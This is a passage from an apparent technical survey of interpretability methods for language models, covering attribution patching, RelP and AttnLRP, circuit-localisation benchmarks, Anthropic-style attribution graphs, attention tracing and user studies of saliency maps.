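The choice of second prompt determines which components patching can detect. If the prompts differ only in whether they use "key" or "keys", a neuron that signals an upcoming verb has the same activation in both, so patching it has no effect, however much the model depends on it.

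Like leave-one-out, activation patching takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\Big|_{x_{\text{orig}}}\right]$$

Attribution patching is gradient×input with the difference between two activations in place of the input. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

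RelP uses the same difference but replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient $\rho_n$, the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big) \cdot \rho_n(x_{\text{orig}})\right]$$

LRP for transformers amounts to gradient×input with parts of the network frozen, so $\rho_n$ is the gradient of that partly frozen network. RelP therefore needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

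### How well RelP predicts the effect of patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on indirect object identification, a standard task in research on circuits. In "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used eight models and 100 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair swaps only the roles of the two names. The output was the difference between the logits of the two names. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

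| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
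| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

The improvement is largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates for MLPs are almost uncorrelated with the measured effects, while RelP's have a correlation of 0.956. For attention outputs, the plain gradient already works well in six of the eight models. RelP raises the correlation by at most 0.03 there, and on GPT-2 small it does slightly worse.

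RelP is weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62. In all three model families tested at more than one size, its correlation for the residual stream falls as the models get bigger. Three families are too few to establish a trend, but the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not hold for a model with many billions of parameters. The test was also limited to prompts from three sentence templates for a single task.

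The experiments used LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated MLPs, but left attention unmodified. Ordinary gradients passed through the attention weights, which CP-LRP would freeze. The gains over attribution patching therefore come from those rules, and the results provide no evidence for holding attention weights constant.

### Why freezing helps

According to Nanda, attribution patching can fail on the residual stream because the activations there are large and LayerNorm is far from linear over such large changes. Freezing the normalization's denominator can help. Suppose the hidden state is (7, 1), RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square of 5, and the output is the first entry minus the second, which gives 1.2. Patching in (1, 7) gives −1.2, a change of −2.4. The ordinary gradient at (7, 1) predicts a change of about −1.54, while the gradient with the denominator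 frozen at 5 predicts exactly −2.4, because both states have the same root mean square.

Both vectors have the same size, so the denominator stays at 5 and the estimate with a frozen denominator is exact. The gradient instead describes what happens if the hidden state starts to move in a straight line towards (1, 7). The vector gets shorter at first, and the denominator shrinks with it. For two vectors of equal size at an angle $\theta$, the gradient's estimate is off by

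$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{orig}})\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

which is $1.2 \cdot 0.72 \approx 0.86$ here, so the gradient predicts a change of only −1.54.

The table adds a patch that only doubles the size of the hidden state, and two patches to the input of a GELU neuron.

| Operation | Original and patch | True change | Gradient | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (7, 1), (1, 7) | −2.40 | −1.54 | −2.40 |
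| RMSNorm | (7, 1), (14, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| GELU | 2, 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| GELU | −2, 2 | 2.00 | −0.34 | 0.09 |

Freezing is exact when a patch changes the hidden state's direction but not its size, or sets a neuron's input to zero. It fails when only the size changes, and it misses almost all of the effect of a neuron that the patch switches on, though it gets the sign right. Swapping two names in a sentence probably changes the direction of the hidden states much more than their size, which would favour RelP. Prompts that differ in length or topic might suit it less.

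### A benchmark for rankings of components

Activation patching is an imperfect standard, because it changes one component at a time and so has the same blind spot as leave-one-out. If two heads do the same job, patching either one may change nothing. The circuit-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests a whole ranking instead. It keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a counterfactual prompt. With $\mathcal{L}_k$ for the resulting logit difference and $N$ for the number of components, the circuit's faithfulness is

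$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_k - \mathcal{L}_0}{\mathcal{L}_N - \mathcal{L}_0}$$

The benchmark score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, for circuits that range from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Ranking the components at random gives a score of about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near zero until half the components are in the circuit and then rises to 1.

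The track has 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple choice and science questions. Arora and colleagues ran many methods on all 12 in their paper on Matryoshka Attribution, a method that learns its ranking. The table shows average scores on the validation set, with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as components. The second column shows what they call compactness, which measures how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits much more weight.

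| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, attention weights not frozen | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Activation patching | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

AttnLRP's ranking scores higher than that of activation patching, the experiment whose results attribution patching and RelP are designed to predict. A method can therefore predict single interventions well without giving the best ranking for a circuit. AttnLRP also needs far less computation, with at most 1,000 backward passes per task against at least 63,000 forward passes for activation patching. The reverse experiment, which restores one original activation in a run on the counterfactual prompt, scored only 0.28 on average,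 and a single component can rarely bring back the answer on its own.

The name RelP covers two different methods here, so its low scores need not contradict its high correlations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the version with frozen attention weights. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, that version scored 0.25, no better than a random order, and unfreezing the weights raised the score to 1.41. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the circuit for this task, found heads that work by changing the queries of later heads. These heads get no relevance through that route when the weights are frozen, which likely explains the low score. However, unfreezing is not a reliable remedy, since it lowered the score on Llama from 1.11 to 0.41 for the same task. AttnLRP, which halves the relevance at each product, scored 1.88 on Llama.

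Arora and colleagues also tried a rule that forces the softmax to pass on all the relevance it receives. It averaged 0.56, lower than either version of RelP. As with token scores, conserving total relevance did not improve the ranking.

### Other attempts to improve the estimate

Kramár and colleagues introduced AtP\* in 2024 to correct two errors in attribution patching. It recomputes the softmax when a query or key changes, which helps with heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. It also repeats the backward pass with individual layers blocked, so that a component's direct and indirect effects are less likely to cancel. Arora and colleagues report results for both AtP\* and their own implementation of attribution patching on eight combinations. Both methods averaged 0.87, but AtP\* took up to 32 times as many backward passes. AttnLRP averaged 1.31 on the same eight.

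GIM, by Edin and colleagues (2026), addresses the same problem with saturated attention using less computation. It halves the attention logits before computing the softmax gradient and leaves the forward pass unchanged. For a head with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this gives weights of 0.91 and 0.09 in the backward pass and makes the gradient about four times as large. GIM and AttnLRP score practically the same, even though AttnLRP passes almost no relevance to the queries and keys of such a head. GIM also leaves out the LRP rule for activation functions, so a gain from the softmax and a loss from the MLPs may have cancelled.

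*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from March 2026, starts with the stored vector of the target token and carries it backwards through the network. At each point, the resulting vector gives a direction in the hidden state that would favour the target. A component's score is the dot product of this vector with the component's output, so the method needs no second prompt. Its rules have adjustable weights for each path. By default, the values get half, the queries and keys get a quarter each, and the two factors of a gated MLP get half each. These weights make the rules almost the same as AttnLRP's. The component experiments compare the method with attribution patching and simpler baselines but not with AttnLRP, so they are better evidence that this family of rules works than that the new method improves on it.

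One of those experiments compared the scores of all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the results of exact activation patching on 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. The scores are therefore far more reliable for the top-ranked heads than for the rest.

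The paper also varied the weights given to different paths on a set of factual prompts. For input tokens, giving 50% to 70% of the weight to the paths that carry content (the values and the ungated half of the MLP) worked best. For heads and neurons, the best share was about 20%, with the other 80% going to queries, keys and gates. The rule that works best for input tokens may therefore be a poor choice for finding components. This is a reason to doubt CP-LRP's component scores in particular, because CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries and keys.

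### A ranking learned through interventions

Matryoshka Attribution (September 2026) starts with the same score for every component and improves the scores by training. At each step it draws a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep. It turns the scores $s_n$ into weights between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha_n = \sigma(s_n + c_k), \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n = k$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. Each component then outputs a mixture, with a share $\alpha_n$ of its own result and a share $1 - \alpha_n$ of its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

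If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them weights of 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones, and one training run provides a ranking for circuits of every size.

The first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Without learning, the procedure scored 1.33 on the benchmark, close to the score of ordinary integrated gradients, and 500 steps of training raised this to 2.06. Training probably helps because later steps measure each component while many others are already partly replaced, so the component scores can account for redundancy.

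The benchmark can also rank edges, the connections between components. Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard for edges at the time of the paper, scoring 5.6 on a secret test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score above 1 means that the circuits have a larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the intact model does. This happens when a ranking puts the components that reduce the difference last, so that the circuit leaves them out. The method is evidently very good at separating these components from those that increase the difference. But if a faithful circuit is one that preserves the model's behaviour, a circuit with five times the model's logit difference is hardly more faithful than one with twice the difference.

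Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits, so they introduced another measure, compactness. On the validation set for edges, the standard version of their method scored 6.59 on the benchmark and integrated gradients scored 1.56, but integrated gradients had the higher average compactness, at 0.93 compared with 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised their method's compactness to 0.92 and lowered its benchmark score only slightly, to 6.29.

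The same pattern holds for individual MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The first pair of columns shows averages over four subject-verb agreement tasks, and the second pair shows averages over four arithmetic tasks, including sums with months and weekdays.

| Method | Agreement, score | Agreement, compactness | Arithmetic, score | Arithmetic, compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.77 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
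| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.81 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.50 | 0.63 | 5.94 | 0.49 |
| Same, with more small budgets | 4.66 | 0.69 | 3.13 | 0.54 |

For agreement, the plain gradient finds small sets of neurons almost as well as any other method, so the choice of method matters little. For arithmetic, the plain gradient is clearly the worst, and AttnLRP also performs worse than integrated gradients.

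### Where the rankings disagree

Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components and found that Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods largely agreed about attention heads but not about MLP blocks. AttnLRP and activation patching gave rankings close to Matryoshka Attribution's learned ranking. The RelP experiments found the same weakness in attribution patching, which usually predicted the effects of attention outputs better than those of MLP outputs. A claim that a particular MLP matters therefore needs to be checked by direct intervention if it is based on plain gradients, while the same claim about a head is safer.

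The learned ranking can't replace LRP for explaining a single prediction, because it describes which components matter for a task on average. Training it also takes hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs with known answers. LRP can score components on a single sentence, even one without a suitable counterfactual. But without a counterfactual, researchers can't check those scores by patching. They can only set a component to zero or to its average value, which can put the model in a state it would never reach on real text.

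## From component scores to an account of the computation

A ranking of components shows which neurons and heads matter for a behaviour, but not what they do. To describe a mechanism, we also need to know what each unit represents, which units feed into which others, and whether the model responds to interventions as the description predicts.

### What a unit stands for

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and others introduced for image classifiers in 2023, splits a relevance map into separate maps for individual hidden units. It runs LRP backwards as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of a selected set $\theta$ of units and sets the rest to zero:

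$$R_i(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In the small ReLU network at the inputs (2, 1), for example, $x_1$ has a relevance of 4 through $h_1$ and −2 through $h_2$, but its total relevance of 2 does not show these separately.

Such a map shows which parts of one input contributed to a unit's activation. To learn what the unit responds to in general, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most. Concept relevance propagation instead collects the inputs where the unit has the most relevance, because a unit can be very active without affecting the output. In both cases a person has to name what the examples have in common, so the label is a hypothesis.

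Achtibat and colleagues applied a similar approach to a small language model, Phi-1.5, when they introduced AttnLRP. They used relevance to find the MLP neurons behind a prediction, labelled them by the texts that activate them most, and then edited their activations to change the model's continuation. The edits are stronger evidence than the labels because they show that the neurons affect the output, but they don't show that the labels cover everything the neurons respond to.

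### Neurons and learned features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). For this reason, researchers often replace neurons with learned features. One way to learn these features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that encodes an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features are easier to label than neurons. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and each model needs its own SAEs.

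Arora and colleagues questioned whether neurons are the worse choice. They used RelP, with attention weights frozen, to rank the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on four types of subject-verb agreement sentence. For each type, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They measured faithfulness and also ablated only the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit contains everything that matters. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when everything is ablated. A circuit that produces 3.8 on its own then has a faithfulness of 0.95, and if the model without the circuit produces 0.2, 5% of the behaviour survives.

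About 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 at each position, were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron once for each position where it acts. SAE features gave circuits of about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", which requires circuits about 100 times as large. The activations inside the MLP suit the task better, probably because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The scoring method also mattered, since neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes instead of one.

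A circuit of 200 neurons may be harder to read than one of 200 features. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers represent the subject's number at the subject and the preposition, and neurons in the last layers promote a verb form at the final noun. This fits what Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b. But the neuron with the highest score responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian and Ukrainian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, according to Arora and colleagues. Its automatic label begins "words indicating qualities or categories", so someone relying on the label would not guess that the neuron is related to agreement.

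### Which units feed which

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Two units in an early layer respond to "Dallas" and "capital", two later units represent "Texas" and "say a capital", and all four have a relevance of 3. The scores would be the same whether "Dallas" feeds "Texas" and "capital" feeds "say a capital", or "Dallas" feeds "say a capital" and "capital" feeds "Texas". We can test which arrangement is right by switching off the "Dallas" unit. The "Texas" unit should become inactive in the first arrangement and stay active in the second.

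Arora and colleagues score a connection by asking how much of the target neuron's activation comes from the source neuron, and then multiplying this share by the target's relevance. With $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the two activations and the derivative taken in the partly frozen network,

$$R_{s \to t} = \frac{a_s}{a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} \cdot R_t$$

This is LRP's basic rule, applied to two neurons that may be several layers apart. The derivative normally includes every route between them. Blocking the gradient at the MLPs in between leaves only the direct connection, and this version gave the most faithful circuits.

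A circuit that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons still needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. That is a small part of the model, but too large for anyone to read as an explanation. RelP's advantage also depends on the size of the units. For connections between whole heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that circuits from RelP and from ordinary attribution patching both deviated from perfect faithfulness by 0.08 on average.

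### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of a traced computation is how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out the state first. Using learned features, Anthropic researchers had found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues later looked for this step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

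They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of that total, except 12 that are active on almost any text. From the remaining 257, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic had found in a different model using a different type of unit.

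To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each one by factors between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top answer. Five of the six groups changed it in ways that fit their labels. With "Texas" suppressed, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The "state" group did not change the top answer. They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

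These results are good evidence for an intermediate step, because if the model linked Dallas directly to Austin, we would not expect suppressing "Texas" to yield other capitals. They are weaker evidence that the 23 neurons form the whole mechanism. The researchers chose those neurons for their readable descriptions and left 234 other high-scoring neurons out of their explanation. They also chose the steering factor separately for each group.

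The researchers applied the same approach to addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found a neuron whose relevance separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. Comparing the neuron's relevance on a random matching sum and a random non-matching one correctly identified the matching sum at least 90% of the time. Other neurons tracked the tens digit or whether the sum was even.

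### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build their graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The substitute is far from exact. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original model for half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the model was very confident. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of every MLP output as an error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt, as CP-LRP does. The resulting network reproduces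 the model's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. This is again gradient×input in a partly frozen network. The MLPs are where the method departs from LRP. LRP passes relevance straight through them, so an LRP map combines all the routes from a token to the output in one number. An attribution graph stops at every feature, so a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" appears as separate links. Error terms have no incoming links, so anything that passes through them can't be traced further back.

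These graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. To check a graph, the researchers strengthen or suppress features and compare the effects on later features and on the output with the graph's predictions. They report that the results generally agree with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended this work.

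### Why a head attended where it did

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what moved from one position to another but not why. CP-LRP and the neuron circuits for Dallas have the same limitation. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gives the word "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show.

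*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the correct option is B. The original graph had a direct link from the "B" in the question to the answer "B". That link is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model picked B over the other options.

Their extension uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If we write the hidden state at the query's position as a sum of feature vectors $u_m$, and the one at the key's position as a sum of feature vectors $v_n$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

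$$\Big(\sum_m u_m\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_n v_n\Big) = \sum_{m,n} u_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the sums include bias and error terms. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to queries and keys, but it scores each side separately and does not record which query feature matched which key feature. In the passage about Shakespeare and Walton, the sum over pairs could show whether an "author" feature on the query side matched a "playwright" feature on the key side. The sum breaks down the score before the softmax, so it also works for heads that put nearly all their weight on one token, where AttnLRP's relevance for queries and keys vanishes.

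In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried the "B" attended to the correct option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. These features matched query features for multiple-choice questions, and the heads also had a general tendency to attend to correct answers. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer shifted accordingly.

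They also studied "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Some heads search for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads could no longer take over for earlier ones that failed. A test that changes one head at a time would have missed most of this mechanism.

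The method still explains scores one position at a time. Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation would also have to cover why the other positions received less, which for now takes manual inspection. The researchers also had to switch from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, so links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

Researchers continue to work on this gap. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say that tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking, and they propose splitting the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

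### Graphs for real failures

Most of these examples use short prompts that researchers chose because they expected a clear mechanism. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* instead applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools. For each mistake, the team looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model towards a correct response, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits.

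Each node in their graphs is the whole hidden state at one layer and position. They find the links into a node by starting a new backward pass from that node's relevance. Running several passes in parallel made the method practical on the tool-use benchmark, where prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens. Hidden states are much coarser units than neurons or features, and they are unlabeled.

Most failures never reached this stage, usually because no single replacement token led to a correct answer.

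| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Tool use (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

In a closer analysis of 57 usable failures from the benchmarks other than GAIA2, the heatmap over the input gave a clue in 34 (60%). If that rate applied to all the usable cases on these three benchmarks, heatmaps would help with about one failure in seven. In a first round of labelling, the annotators found an explanation in the heatmap or the graph for 18 of 21 instruction-following failures and 12 of 19 programming failures, but only 5 of 16 mathematics failures. In one mathematics failure, a model had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}$ and chose the wrong digit, which is hard to explain without seeing how it computed the power.

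Judging whether a heatmap offers a clue is also subjective. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases and about half of the others. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases.

The most common pattern was too little relevance on a word that should have mattered. One prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after a few words. In a larger model's heatmap, the word "commas" counted as evidence against writing the comma, but in the smallest model's heatmap it did not. This suggests that the smallest model broke the rule because it gave the rule no weight, rather than giving it some weight and overriding it.

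Another failure was of the second kind. The model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap showed substantial evidence for the brackets, but the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher. In the graph, the evidence for the brackets grew sharply at layer 16, but "First" gained more in later layers. The graph shows where these gains occurred but not why "First" gained more. The model may have kept copying, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, but confirming this would require examining the heads that did the copying.

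The team also found that the instructions receive more relevance in the direction of the correct token in larger models, and took this as evidence that scale fixes the failures for the right reasons. But part of this shift is guaranteed, because the scores divide up the logit difference and so must move towards the correct token when the model starts to prefer it. Only the distribution of the shift over the prompt is informative.

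### Automatic descriptions

People had to label the groups in the Dallas circuit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For every neuron in a circuit, it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It uses these two profiles because the text just before a neuron's position is often not enough to explain its activity. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens did not explain it well.

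The program then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output, the program sets their similarity to zero to keep them in separate groups. One language model writes descriptions of each group. Another predicts the scores from only a description and the text, and the description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

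On the eight groups that people had picked out for the Dallas prompt, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while an expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. The program had an advantage because it could choose the best of 20 attempts for each description. A high score means only that the description fits the attribution scores, so if RelP misses a neuron's effect on attention, the description will miss it too.

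Steering provides a separate check. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5% probability. When the researchers switched off the automatically found group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. With the group "capital city first token" switched off, the model answered "Texas". Switching off most other groups individually had little effect.

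They also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to advise a user to take five leftover pills at once. They traced circuits for 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and steered each group on the original prompt. The table shows how often the model gave harmful advice with steering, compared with 28% without it. The correlation is between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful advice across the variants.

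| Automatic label | Correlation | Harmful with group off | Harmful with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest. Switching off "Medication safety deflection", however, eliminated the harmful advice and left the answers coherent, even though the group's label and correlation both suggest that it protects against such advice. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal. One likely reason is that the circuits explain only the first token of the model's reply, while the advice comes later. A group can make a cautious opening more likely and still be necessary for the harmful advice that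 follows.

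## What people learn from attribution maps

Switching off a group of neurons labeled "Medication safety deflection" made a model's harmful advice disappear, though most people who read the label would expect the advice to get worse. Researchers test whether explanations help people anticipate a model's behavior by asking them to predict its output on new inputs, with and without having seen explanations.

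Four studies tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used text classifiers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used image classifiers. All four studies hid the explanation for the input people were asked about, because it could reveal the output.

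| Study | Data | Explanations | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Text and tables | LIME and four others, not LRP | 32 students | The same people before they saw explanations |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Images | LRP | 64 people with a technical background | No maps |
| *Explain, Edit, and Understand* | Text | LIME, integrated gradients, word weights | 173 online workers | No explanations |
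| Colin and colleagues | Images | Six methods, not LRP | 1,150 online workers | No maps, or maps unrelated to the model |

### Predicting an image classifier

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether LRP maps help people predict the output of a VGG-16 network that names the objects in photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, or in some cases a horse, in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps of those 12. Those who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14.

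The maps had a larger effect on what people looked for. With maps, 84% of the features participants named were things a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. A network may well respond to colour or contrast, but a map of pixels can't easily show these because they are properties of the whole picture.

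Across all groups, participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%. They predicted its mistakes less accurately than chance. The maps helped little when the network had missed an object, because in those cases they usually marked almost nothing.

The choice of LRP rule may have limited the benefit. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP over LIME after a pilot study in which most participants preferred maps that follow the contours of objects. They used the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Sixt and colleagues had found that with this rule the later layers of VGG-16 hardly affect a map's pattern, so the study's maps may have contained more information about the photographs than about the network's decisions.

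Colin and colleagues tested whether the value of a map depends on the task. Participants saw 15 images over three rounds, each with the classifier's output, and after every round they predicted the output for seven new images. As a control, one group saw maps that marked visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the classifier, because any map at all might make people pay more attention. The table shows accuracy in the last round for some of the groups.

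| Shown during learning | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient×input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The husky classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow, and several kinds of map helped people notice this. Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad helped significantly in both the husky and leaf tasks. Gradient×input, the closest of the six methods to LRP's basic rule, gave no significant benefit in any task, and no method helped in the fox task.

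Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to its shape or its colour. In their data, maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation across three tasks, but it fits the fox case well.

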